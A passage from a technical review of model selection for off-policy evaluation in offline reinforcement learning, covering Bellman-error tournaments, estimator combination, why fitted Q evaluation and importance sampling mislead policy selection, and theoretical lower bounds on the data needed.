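Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, introduced LSTD-Tournament, named after a classic method for fitting linear value functions. It avoids squaring the TD errors. If a function gives the correct values for a policy, its TD errors average zero for every state and action, so they also average zero after multiplication by any function of the state and action. The tournament uses the candidate functions as these multipliers and records the worst violation:

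$$\text{loss}(Q_i)=\max_k\left|\frac1n\sum Q_k(s,a)\,\delta_i\right|,\qquad \delta_i=r+\gamma Q_i(s',\pi(s'))-Q_i(s,a)$$

In the example of the lucky and unlucky states, the compressed function has TD errors of 2.5 and −2.5 on the second step, which cancel in a plain average. Multiplying them by the correct function's values, 10 and 0, gives 25 and 0, and the average over all transitions is 6.25. The correct function's loss is zero apart from sampling error. The method doesn't require an extra network or a choice of resolution.

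To test it, the team needed value functions with known errors. FQE runs were too unstable, so they made 15 versions of Hopper with different gravity and another 15 with different amounts of random force. In each set, one version served as the real environment and supplied a log of 3,200 transitions. The team calculated a candidate value function for each of the 15 versions by simulating the policy 128 times from each logged point. Because one candidate was always correct, the test was easier than a real problem, in which every estimate has errors.

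LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Some others occasionally did better but failed badly when a different version of the environment served as the real one. For example, choosing the simulator that best predicted the next state worked poorly when the environment was very noisy. When the logged data came from policies very unlike the ones under evaluation, no method did consistently well, and in one of the gravity tests LSTD-Tournament was worse than choosing a value function at random. This baseline chooses a random value function, not a random policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured the error in each policy's estimated value and left the choice of policy to future work.

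They also expected, and found, that selection is hardest when the simulators differ moderately, because any choice gives an accurate value when they are nearly identical, and the right one is easy to identify from the log when they are very different.

### Pairwise Bellman validation

The guarantee for LSTD-Tournament weakens when two candidates are nearly identical, as FQE runs with similar settings often are. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, address this with pairwise Bellman validation (PBV). It multiplies the TD errors by the difference between two candidates, h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ, and subtracts a penalty:

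$$\text{score}_{ij}=\left|\frac1n\sum h(s,a)\,\delta_i\right|-\frac14\left|\frac1n\sum h(s,a)\big[h(s,a)-\gamma h(s',\pi(s'))\big]\right|$$

The score of Qᵢ is the largest value over all opponents Qⱼ, and PBV selects the candidate with the lowest score. If Qⱼ is correct, h is exactly the error of Qᵢ, so the test gives most weight to the places where Qᵢ is wrong. If no candidate is correct, a wildly wrong opponent could produce a huge h and, without the penalty, give even the best candidate a bad score. The penalty limits the influence of such opponents because it grows with the square of h, while the first term grows only in proportion to h. A second version of PBV uses importance weights to emphasize the states that the evaluated policy would visit.

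The team reused the Hopper tests and added 220 cases from the D4RL part of the DOPE benchmark. These cover four robots, with five datasets and 11 policies for each. The team ran FQE with 60 combinations of settings and stopping points in each added case. The table gives the average error in a policy's estimated value when 3,200 transitions are used to choose the estimate. The Hopper errors are in units of return, and the D4RL errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies for that robot.

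| Method | Hopper, ordinary log | Hopper, poor coverage | D4RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV with importance weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

PBV was the most accurate on the ordinary Hopper logs, and both versions did better than LSTD-Tournament under poor coverage. On D4RL, all the tournament methods were about equally inaccurate. An error of 0.6 is large, since someone who knew the best and worst values could guess the midpoint for every policy and never be off by more than 0.5. The estimates could still rank the policies correctly if the errors were similar for all of them, but they are too inaccurate to show whether a policy beats the working policy.

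Better coverage reduced error far more than a better tournament did. Van der Laan and colleagues also created logs for the same robots and policies in which each of the 11 policies produced about one-eleventh of the episodes. On these logs, the average error of the tournament methods fell to between 0.09 and 0.12. This supports the view that the usual D4RL logs lack the information needed to evaluate many of these policies, and that no rule for choosing among FQE runs can supply it. The comparison did not include a random choice among the 60 FQE estimates or test which policy a developer would select.

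### Combining estimators

*OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of several estimators, because choosing one estimate discards whatever information the others contain. It resamples the logged episodes many times to measure how much each estimate varies and how the estimates vary together, then chooses weights that sum to 1 and minimize the estimated squared error. For example, if two unbiased estimators have independent errors with variances of 4 and 1, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the combined variance is 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8, which is lower than the variance of either estimator alone.

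Nie, Chandak and colleagues report that using a weighted average of the estimates led to better policy choices than other ways of using the estimators in healthcare and robotics tasks. However, averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimators share. If every FQE run overestimates a policy by 10 because the log lacks the actions that policy would take, any average with weights that sum to 1 also overestimates it by 10. Resampling the log may not reveal the error either, because every resample lacks the same actions.

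### Repeated data splitting

The procedure in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* averages scores over several splits of a small dataset and then retrains:

1. Split the episodes at random into training and validation halves several times.
2. On each split, train a policy with every combination of algorithm and settings, and estimate its value on the validation half.
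3. Average each combination's estimates over the splits.
4. Retrain the best combination on all the data and deploy the result.

In the earlier example with three informative episodes, the chance that some split has at least one of them in each half rises from 75.4% with one split to 99.9% with five. The last step also lets the deployed policy learn from the whole dataset.

The retrained policy has no validation score. The procedure selects a way of training, and retraining with the held-out validation episodes or a different random seed may produce a better or worse policy than those it evaluated. With five splits, it also needs five times as many training and evaluation runs, and someone must still choose the estimator. If FQE greatly overestimates the same kind of policy on every split, averaging won't correct the error.

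### Simulators that report their uncertainty

*SOReL and TOReL* (Fellows et al., 2025) uses a Bayesian approach to warn about sparse data, which FQE doesn't do. It infers a range of environments consistent with the log instead of fitting one simulator. A policy's value is fairly certain if it earns about the same return in all of them, but if its return ranges from very low to very high, the log doesn't contain enough information to evaluate it.

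SOReL trains a policy in this way and uses the remaining uncertainty to predict the policy's regret, which is how far its performance will fall short of the optimum. The theory measures that uncertainty by the posterior information loss. TOReL applies the same idea to tuning other offline algorithms. Fellows and colleagues report that SOReL predicted regret accurately and that TOReL's choices were competitive with those of the best online tuning methods. Competing with online tuning is harder than beating a random choice. The approach can still fail if none of the simulators can represent the real environment, because they may all give the same wrong value.

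### How the Bellman-based methods compare

The Bellman-based methods all have fewer settings to choose than FQE, but they need either a good value function among the candidates or a log that covers what the candidates would do. The papers that included a random choice in their tests mostly show the comparison in charts, without an average gain.

| Method | Main assumption | Test bed | Comparison with random | Settings still to choose |
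|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVFT | One candidate function is close to the optimal values | Five Atari games, four control problems, three robots | Included; no consistent gain on the robots | Range of resolutions |
| BVFT choosing among FQE runs | One FQE run is accurate for each policy | Three robots | Random ranking included in the robot tests | FQE configurations to try |
| IBES | One candidate function is close to optimal, and the log covers an optimal policy and all candidates | Cartpole, Acrobot, two Atari games | Included; no consistent gain on Atari | Network sizes to try |
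| FQE shortlist, then IBES | The shortlist contains a good policy with accurate values | Cartpole, Acrobot | Included; no average gain given | FQE's settings, shortlist length, network sizes |
| LSTD-Tournament | One value function is correct for the policy | Variants of Hopper | Random choice of value function; worse than random in one test | Whether to normalize |
| PBV | One value function is fairly accurate, and its rivals' errors show up in the log | Variants of Hopper, four D4RL robots | Not included | Size of the penalty, FQE configurations to try |

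## Why value estimates mislead on trained policies

An estimator can be very inaccurate and still select better than chance. If random noise affects every candidate in the same way, picking the policy with the highest estimate is never worse on average than picking at random, however large the noise. Selection does worse than chance only when the errors favor bad policies. Such errors can come from how the candidates were trained and from the narrow coverage of real logs.

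### When the highest estimate loses to a random pick

Suppose each candidate's estimate is its true value plus noise, and the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every candidate. Then a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to get the highest estimate. For any draw of the noise that puts the worse candidate first, swapping only the noise of these two puts the better one first, because it now has the noise the worse one had and a higher true value. The swapped draw is as likely as the original, so each way for the worse candidate to come first is matched by an equally likely way for the better one to.

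The gain over a random choice is N times the covariance between a candidate's value and its chance of selection, and under these conditions that covariance cannot be negative. Very large noise reduces the gain to almost nothing but never makes it a loss. An error shared by all candidates has no effect because it cancels in the comparison. These results hold on average over many logs, and a single log can still lead to a bad choice.

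When errors are skewed, picking the policy with the higher estimate can be worse than picking at random, even if every estimate is right on average. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows that this can happen even with real trials of both policies. Suppose policy A always earns 0.3, while policy B earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. B is better, with an average of 0.4. But after one trial of each, A looks better 60% of the time, because B earns nothing that often.

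Errors of unequal size can do much more damage. As an illustration with invented numbers, let nine policies be worth 0.6 each and one be worth 0. All ten estimates are unbiased with normally distributed errors, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the good policies and 1 for the bad one. The highest of the nine good estimates is usually about 0.67, and the bad policy's estimate exceeds that about 25% of the time. A random pick would choose the bad policy only 10% of the time. The table also shows what happens with more bad policies or more data:

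| Candidates | Error spread (good, bad) | Chance of a bad pick | Expected value of pick | Mean-policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good, one bad | 0.05, 1 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Five good, five bad | 0.05, 1 | 77% | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Nine good, one bad, 4 times the data | 0.025, 0.5 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Nine good, one bad, 16 times the data | 0.0125, 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.60 | 0.54 |

With five bad policies, overestimating just one by chance can be enough to get it chosen, so a large candidate set with many poorly estimated policies is especially risky. More data solve the problem here because the errors are random, but they would not remove a constant overestimate of a bad policy.

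If the deployer knew the standard deviation of each estimate's error, subtracting it from the estimate would reduce the chance of a bad pick in the first row from 25% to about 5%. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) reports a similar benefit for one-step decisions. In its experiments, plain and weighted importance sampling sometimes selected policies worse than the behavior policy when datasets were small. Selecting by a cautious bound on each policy's value avoided very poor policies, and the tightest bound never chose one worse than the behavior policy. Such bounds are much harder to get for FQE, because the logged data may not reveal FQE's largest errors.

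### Plots of estimated against true return

Plotting each candidate's estimate against its true return can show which kind of error is present. Qin and colleagues describe two patterns in plots from the 52-task *NeoRL* study. Where a candidate set contained many extremely poor policies, both FQE and weighted importance sampling gave some of them high estimates and others low ones, so the points formed a vertical band, much like the illustration with five bad policies. In other cases the true returns differed widely but the estimates were nearly the same, so the points formed a horizontal band. Small errors then decide which policy ranks first, and selection is close to a random choice.

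In the Atari plot by Liu and colleagues, each point is one CQL policy's FQE estimate from one of five datasets. Accurate estimates would lie close to a rising line, but these show almost no such trend. The policy selected using FQE varied with the dataset on these games, and on Walker2d it varied even between runs on the same data.

This kind of variation brings selection closer to random, but not below it, as long as it is about equally large for all candidates. It could explain the Atari results, where FQE did not reliably beat a random pick. It very probably does not explain Walker2d, where the top pick fell below the mean on all nine tasks. The errors there probably favored bad policies, though the reason is not clear from the plots alone.

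### Importance weights over long episodes

Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the candidate policy is deterministic. A logged episode of 20 steps matches the candidate's choices throughout with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so a log of 10,000 episodes contains about 0.01 matching episodes on average. About 99% of such logs contain none, and plain importance sampling then estimates the candidate's value as zero, whatever its true value. In the remaining 1%, a single episode usually gets a weight of about a million, and the estimate is about 105 times that episode's return. The estimates are correct on average over all logs, but almost no individual estimate is close to the true value.

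Weighting each reward only by the actions up to that point helps with the early rewards. But after 13 steps, only about one of the 10,000 episodes still matches the candidate, so later rewards contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

If every candidate gets an estimate of zero, the estimates are no help in choosing among them. If only some candidates have matching episodes in the log, a candidate without matches looks worthless when returns are positive. When returns are negative, as in *NeoRL*'s industrial plant, its estimate of zero is better than any possible result, so plain importance sampling would rank the candidates least like the log first. Weighted importance sampling gives no estimate when nothing matches, which at least makes the problem visible.

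Weighting can also favor the worse policy when both candidates are equally close to the behavior policy. Doroudi and colleagues show this with a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where each further move right earns 10. The behavior policy chooses left or right with equal probability for 200 steps. One candidate goes left 99% of the time and earns about 198, while the other goes right 99% of the time and earns about 1,730.

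With 1,000 logged episodes, plain importance sampling ranked the worse policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time. Selecting by the weighted estimate would earn about 270 on average, compared with about 960 for choosing between the two policies at random. The better policy's rewards depend on long runs of moves to the right, which are rare in the log. A model fitted to the same log can still identify the better policy, so the errors come from the weighting, not from a lack of data.

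The same paper shows that importance sampling can favor policies that do well in short episodes. In one example, each episode randomly lasted either 2 or 80 steps. One policy did well only in the short episodes and was worth 1.39, while the other did well only in the long ones and was worth about 39.5. Their median importance sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01, respectively. Most long logged episodes got almost no weight because their weights were products of many small ratios, so the estimates reflected only the short episodes. This could matter in an educational game, where a bad policy may make students leave early. Doroudi and colleagues propose estimating the value separately for each episode length and combining the results. This corrected the choice in this example, but in another, where the policy affected episode length, their practical version could still choose the worse policy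 more than half the time.

These constructed examples isolate the mechanism because every probability is known. Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2021), also derive a formal result on how poor the plain estimates become when the two policies differ too much. How much the mechanism contributed to the failures on trained neural network policies can only be inferred. It cannot explain FQE's failures, since FQE uses no importance weights.

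### How errors accumulate in FQE

FQE's regression errors tend to be largest where it must extrapolate to actions missing from the log, and each round passes them on to the next. If ε(s,a) is the error that one round makes for a state and action, the estimate after many rounds equals

$$\hat Q^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This formula comes from *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021). The last term is the return the candidate would earn if the errors were rewards. If γ is 0.99 and the error averages 0.1 along the states and actions a candidate reaches, FQE overestimates that candidate's value by 10. It does not overestimate a candidate that stays where the errors average zero. The errors in the value estimates therefore differ systematically between candidates, which violates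 the condition that protects selection from doing worse than chance.

The estimates can also grow without limit. Suppose the log holds one transition with zero reward, and the true value is zero everywhere. FQE fits a single weight w and estimates value as w times a feature of the state and action. The feature is 1 for the logged pair and 2 for the candidate's next state and action. With γ = 0.9, each target is 0.9 × 2w, so each round multiplies w by 1.8. An initial error of 0.01 grows to about 1,275 after 20 rounds. For a second candidate whose next action has a feature of 1, each round multiplies w by 0.9, so the error shrinks toward zero. With the same log and settings, FQE gives a huge estimate for one policy and a nearly correct estimate for the other, although both have a true value of zero.

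If the log also contains one transition from the missing state and action, and that transition gives no reward and ends the episode, w shrinks instead of growing. The regression now has to fit both transitions, and each round multiplies w by 0.36. Researchers call the combination that makes such growth possible the "deadly triad": data from another policy, targets built from the current estimates, and a function that generalizes between states and actions.

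To contain this kind of growth on *NeoRL*, Qin and colleagues set the upper limit on FQE's targets at

$$v_{\max}=\frac{1.2\,r_{\max}-0.2\,r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards in the validation data. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 120, while no policy can be worth more than 100. Limiting the targets makes the error smaller but doesn't necessarily change the ranking, since a candidate with an estimate near 120 still comes ahead of any accurately estimated one. Liu and colleagues instead excluded candidates whose estimates were impossibly high, which removes the worst cases but not overestimates within the possible range.

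The explosions are direct evidence that errors accumulated in FQE on these tasks, but it is only an inference that they caused the poor choices on Walker2d. Checking whether the top picks had estimates close to the limit would test this.

### Candidates trained on the same errors

Offline RL training often looks for actions with high estimated values, so it also finds actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate would be 1.54 on average. A second estimator whose errors were independent of the first's would value the chosen action at 0 on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, it would value that action at 0.77 on average. If a policy chose its action without using the estimates, neither estimator would overestimate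 that action on average.

FQE may share errors with the training algorithm because both learn from the same log or use similar networks. In control tasks, Paine and colleagues found the most overestimation for D4PG, less for critic regularized regression, and the least for behavior cloning, both before and after they ran FQE. This order matches how strongly each algorithm optimized for high estimates.

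This experiment isolates the effect of the policy update but leaves two possible explanations for it. D4PG's policies exploited errors in the value function and also moved further from the logged actions, and either could make their values hard to estimate.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues separated these explanations on HalfCheetah, using a log from a medium-quality policy. They trained policies with an algorithm that alternates between estimating values and improving the policy. For 1,000 logged state-action pairs, they compared the estimated values with the returns from three real runs each. The value function used in training became biased toward overestimation. They also trained new value functions from scratch for the same policies, using separate data from the same behavior policy. These did not have the same bias, although their squared errors tended to grow as the policies moved away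 from the behavior policy.

Shared errors therefore caused the upward bias, while distance from the log was associated with larger errors in general. In a related test of 90 policies from different training runs and stages, those whose action probabilities differed more from the behavior policy's tended to have larger squared errors. These tests measured errors in values at logged states and actions, not which policy a deployer would choose.

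A small grid world in the same paper shows how repeated training steps make the problem worse. One state reliably gives a reward of 1, while many bad states give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A single reward from a bad state exceeds 1 about 7% of the time, so if the log had one visit to each of 50 bad states, about three would look better than the good one. Repeated training on the same log steers the policy toward these states, and their exaggerated values spread to the states that lead to them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation.

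Evaluating policies on held-out data removes errors caused by chance in the training data, but splitting a log leaves both halves missing the same actions. The Atari experiment and the larger *NeoRL* study both used held-out data for selection and still had poor results, so chance errors in the training data cannot be the only cause.

### Narrow logs

Companies usually have good reason not to vary a working policy, since experiments may cost money or endanger people. A recommendation system, for example, shows the most relevant items and almost never shows irrelevant ones as an experiment. Some logs are also short. A power network that splits its records into weekly episodes collects about 52 per year.

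In the *NeoRL* logs for simulated robots, only about one action in five is randomly varied. Even the largest Walker2d log, with 9,999 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, would contain only about 3,200 places where five varied actions occur in a row, and about one place where ten do. Those ten actions would also be informative only if they resembled the candidate policy's choices. The log therefore provides very little evidence about what happens when a policy departs from the usual actions for long. Collecting more episodes of the same kind mostly adds examples of the usual behavior.

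Poor coverage does the most harm when it varies between candidates. If the weak MOPO policies among *NeoRL*'s Walker2d candidates took actions further from the logged data than the others did, their estimates would have had larger errors, as in the example of one bad policy with a much larger error than nine good ones. Checking which algorithm trained each policy that FQE ranked highest would show whether this happened.

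The strongest experimental evidence on coverage comes from van der Laan and colleagues, who found that using logs from the candidate policies themselves greatly reduced the error in estimated values. Their comparison isolates the log's effect on accuracy, but not its effect on which policy is chosen. Qin and colleagues suggest low coverage only as a possible reason for the failures in *NeoRL*.

Training results also suggest that coverage matters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared their repeated procedure with a one-step version, which estimates only the behavior policy's values and improves the policy once. It avoids having to evaluate any other policy. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, the two versions had these results:

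| Log | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality policy | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-quality policy | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-quality policy | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Not evaluating new policies improved results on the narrower logs but worsened them on the random HalfCheetah log, which covers more actions. But the random log also came from a much worse policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

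### Settings that the log cannot validate

FQE needs a network size, a learning rate and a number of training steps, and these affect how it extrapolates and whether its estimates explode. Regression error on held-out data is not a reliable way to choose them. In the example with one logged transition, every round fits its target exactly, so the regression error stays at zero while the estimate for a worthless policy rises to 1,275.

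Good settings for one kind of task may be poor for another. The documentation for d3rlpy, a widely used offline RL library, notes in *Offline Policy Selection* that FQE usually works for policies with discrete actions but seems to need tuning to rank policies with continuous actions, such as those for *NeoRL*'s robots. Liu and colleagues point out that clipped importance sampling, an importance-based estimator that limits the largest weights, is also sensitive to its settings, specifically where that limit is set.

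Details beyond the listed settings can matter too. Paine and colleagues' version of FQE predicted a distribution of returns, while Qin and colleagues used the same settings to predict a single value. Such a distribution normally covers a fixed range of returns, which keeps the estimates from growing without limit. Paine and colleagues found that the two versions gave similar estimates on their tasks, so this change may not explain the failures on *NeoRL*. But their test could not show whether the settings would also suit a single-value version on much narrower data.

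A poor FQE setting doesn't favor bad policies by itself, but it can harm selection by exaggerating errors that already differ between candidates, for example by letting the estimates explode only for policies that stray from the logged data. No published experiment has ranked the *NeoRL* candidates under different FQE settings on the same log, so it is unclear how many of the bad choices better settings would have prevented.

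## What theory proves about the difficulty of selection

Better estimators might avoid some of the errors that mislead selection, but a log can contain too little information for any method to select reliably. Several theorems give the number of logged episodes a method needs to do so, whichever estimator it uses. The main ones for selection come from Liu and colleagues, who also found no consistent gain over a random choice in their Atari experiments.

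### Sound selection

In symbols, with Π for the candidate set, π† for its best policy and D for the log, a selection method L is (ε, δ)-sound in a given environment if

$$\Pr_{D}\big(J(L(D,\Pi))\ \ge\ J(\pi^\dagger)-\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, a sound method picks a policy whose value is within 0.05 of the best candidate's at least 90% of the time over the logs the behavior policy might produce.

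The sample complexity of selection is the fewest episodes with which some method is sound in every environment of a given size. Whoever collects the log may choose the best possible behavior policy, but must do so before knowing which environment it will run in.

### Accurate evaluation gives accurate selection

Suppose an evaluation method estimates the value of each of N candidate policies, and each estimate fails, meaning it is off by more than ε/2, with probability δ/N. The probability that any estimate fails is then at most δ. If none fails, the method overestimates the policy it picks by at most ε/2 and underestimates the best one by at most ε/2, so the policy with the highest estimate has a value at most ε below that of the best candidate.

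The N estimates don't have to be independent for this argument to hold, so the same logged data can be used for all of them, and the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For example, if an estimator averages n independent values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that n = 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε² is enough. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 740 episodes for one policy, 1,850 for 256 and 3,140 for 162,864. Importance weights make the averaged values much larger, which increases all three numbers but leaves their ratios the same.

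The argument also assumes that the candidates don't depend on the log used to evaluate them, which is true if that log was held out from training. If they do depend on it, the estimates must be accurate for every policy that training might have produced. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Bai and Wang, 2020) proves that a simple simulator, learned by counting transitions in the log, can give accurate estimates for all deterministic policies at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes H³S/(d_m ε²) episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states, ε is the allowed error, and d_m is the smallest nonzero probability with which the behavior policy visits any state and action at a given step. For 10 steps, 100 states, a d_m of 0.001 and an error of 1 on returns of up to 10, this is 100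 million episodes. For policies that the simulator rates close to the best, the factor S disappears and the requirement falls to one million episodes.

### Sound selection gives accurate evaluation

Choosing the best policy looks easier than estimating its value, since the choice needs only an ordering. Liu and colleagues proved that it is no easier in the worst case, by showing how to turn any sound selection method into an evaluation method. To evaluate a policy π whose return lies between 0 and V_max:

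1. Add a new start state with two actions. One pays a known reward r and ends the episode, while the other pays nothing and leads to the original environment.
2. Define two candidates. One takes the fixed reward, so its value is exactly r. The other enters the original environment and follows π, so its value is J(π).
3. Add records of the two new actions to the log. The analyst can invent as many as necessary, because their results are known.
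4. Run the selection method. If it picks the fixed reward, J(π) is very probably no more than r + ε′, where ε′ is the method's tolerance. If it picks π, J(π) is very probably at least r − ε′.
5. Set r to the middle of the remaining range and repeat until the range is no wider than ε′. The estimate is the midpoint of the final range.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, the true value is 37 and the tolerance is 4:

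| Fixed reward r | Method picks | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | fixed reward | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | π | 25 to 50 |
| 37.5 | π | 37.5 to 50 |
| 43.75 | fixed reward | 37.5 to 43.75 |
| 40.625 | fixed reward | 37.5 to 40.625 |

The estimate is 39.06, about 2 too high. The third pick was wrong, but a sound method may make that mistake because the two candidates differ by only 0.5. A wrong pick in the last row would also have been within the tolerance and would have made the estimate 42.19. As long as every pick is within the tolerance, the error is at most 6, which is 1.5 times the tolerance. For the whole procedure to fail at most 5% of the time, each of the five picks may fail at most 1% of the time.

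A selection method that needed little data would therefore yield an evaluation method that also needed little, so any proof that evaluation needs a lot of data applies to selection too. The constructed choice also resembles the one a company faces when it considers replacing a working policy of known value r with π.

### An exponential lower bound

Liu and colleagues adapted a construction from *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) to find how much data evaluation needs. The environment is a chain of H states. In each state, only the behavior policy's least frequent action leads to the next state, and every other action leads to a dead end with no reward. Only the last state can give a reward. The policy being evaluated always takes the action that leads onward.

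With A actions and H steps, the behavior policy completes the chain in at most one episode in Aᴴ. For two actions and 20 steps, this is about one in a million. Suppose the last state gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.5 or 0.3, and the alternative is a fixed reward of 0.4. Telling the two cases apart with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 18 visits to the last state, or about 19 million logged episodes. Running the candidate policy would distinguish them in about 150 episodes, because it reaches the last state every time.

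For environments with more than 2H states and returns between 0 and 1, Liu and colleagues conclude that any sound selection method needs on the order of Aᴴ⁻¹/ε² episodes in the worst case. With ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Actions | Steps | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 10 | 51,000 |
| 2 | 20 | 52 million |
| 8 | 5 | 410,000 |
| 8 | 10 | 13 billion |

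The bound is exponential only when episodes are long and there are many states. Xiao and colleagues proved that the number of logged episodes needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows as A^min(H, S − 1), for A actions, H steps per episode and S states, and that this many is also enough, up to polynomial factors. In the Lyft coupon problem, with eight states and two actions, the exponential factor is at most 2⁷ = 128, however many weeks an episode lasts. In larger problems, the worst-case growth is exponential even when the behavior policy earns almost as much as the optimal one.

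### Conditions that make FQE reliable

Selection becomes tractable when the log covers what the candidates would do. Let d_h^π(s,a) be the probability that candidate π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and let μ_h(s,a) be the same probability for the behavior policy. The log covers the candidates if some moderate constant C satisfies

$$\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le C\qquad\text{for every candidate }\pi\text{ and all }h,s,a$$

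If a candidate takes a particular action in a particular state in 20% of its episodes and the behavior policy does so in 1%, C is at least 20. In the chain, C is at least Aᴴ.

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data*, give a simple argument for why this ratio matters. Suppose one state gives a reward of either +1 or −1 and all other states give zero. A candidate policy that reaches this state in 5% of episodes has a value of either 0.05 or −0.05. If the behavior policy reaches it in one episode in 10,000, an analyst needs about 10,000 episodes on average to see it once.

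Coverage is enough when the states are few enough to count separately. Otherwise FQE has to generalize between states, and its function class (the set of value functions that its regression can produce) must also be suitable. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, summarize which assumptions are sufficient when the log covers every possible policy:

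| Assumption in addition to coverage | Enough for efficient evaluation? |
|---|---|
| The class contains the candidate's true value function | No |
| The class contains every policy's true value function | No |
| The same, with a linear class, complete logged episodes and a known behavior policy | Yes, with a specially designed method |
| Bellman completeness | Yes, with FQE |

Bellman completeness means that if FQE starts a round with any function in the class and computes the exact expected targets, the result is also in the class. This prevents approximation errors from multiplying from one round to the next.

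In the earlier example of FQE with a single weight w, the function class contains the true values but isn't complete. The true value is zero everywhere, which w = 0 represents exactly. From any other w, one exact round of FQE gives 1.8w for the logged state-action pair and 0 for the missing pair, which ends the episode without a reward. The class can't represent these values because it always gives the missing pair twice the value of the logged one.

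Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues proved that without completeness, evaluation can need exponentially many episodes even when C grows only as H³. The difficulty comes from states that have the same value under every function in the class but lead to different next states. In a large environment, each state probably appears at most once in the log, so the analyst has to treat such states as one. The log may cover this merged environment very poorly even though it covers the original well.

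"Efficient" here means that the number of episodes grows polynomially, but it can still be enormous. The guarantee for the special method in the table requires C⁵H⁷d³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the linear class. With C = 2, ten steps, ten features and an error of 1 on returns of up to 10, this comes to 320 billion episodes. The guarantee covers only this algorithm, which may need far fewer episodes than that.

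### Conditions for Bellman-error selection

Selecting the value function with the smallest Bellman error has stricter requirements. The log must cover an optimal policy as well as all the candidates, and at least one candidate value function must be close to optimal. Let ε_sub be the smallest Bellman error among the candidates and ε_est the error in estimating it. Liu and colleagues show that the selected policy is then, with high probability, within

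$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}$$

of the best candidate. More data reduce only ε_est. Suppose that episodes last 20 steps with rewards of up to 1, C is 10, and the best candidate function violates the Bellman equation by a root-mean-square average of 0.1, so that ε_sub is 0.01. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee allows a loss of 12.6 out of a possible 20. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the violation would have to average less than 0.008.

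Data that covers only the optimal policy is not enough to guarantee a good policy, even with a complete function class. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem with four candidate value functions, one of which is optimal. Two opening actions are almost equally good if the learner knows which final action to take next. After one of them, the right final action appears in the log, but after the other, it is one of two actions that never appear there, and the wrong one carries a penalty of 2. A cautious learner therefore needs to know which opening action leads to the logged final action, and guessing loses about half a point on average.

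The better policy can be identified either by detecting the tiny difference Δ between the rewards of the opening actions or by seeing the same intermediate state twice. The number of samples needed grows as the smaller of 1/Δ² and √S, where S is the number of states. If Δ is 0.001 and there are a trillion states, both quantities equal one million.

Liu, Snyder and Wei also show that choosing a value function can be a poor way to choose an action, even when only two functions are consistent with the log. Suppose one function assigns 1 to action x and 0 to action y, while the other assigns them 0.49 and 0.51. A common cautious rule is to choose the function with the lower best value and act on it, which means taking y and losing 1 if the other function is correct. Choosing the action with the better worst case means taking x, which loses at most 0.02.

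### Why the conditions are hard to check

The coverage ratio C depends on which states the candidate would reach, and we can't determine this from a log that lacks those states. If a state never appears in 10,000 logged episodes, the behavior policy very probably reaches it in less than 0.03% of episodes, but a candidate might reach it in every episode. C would then be over 3,000.

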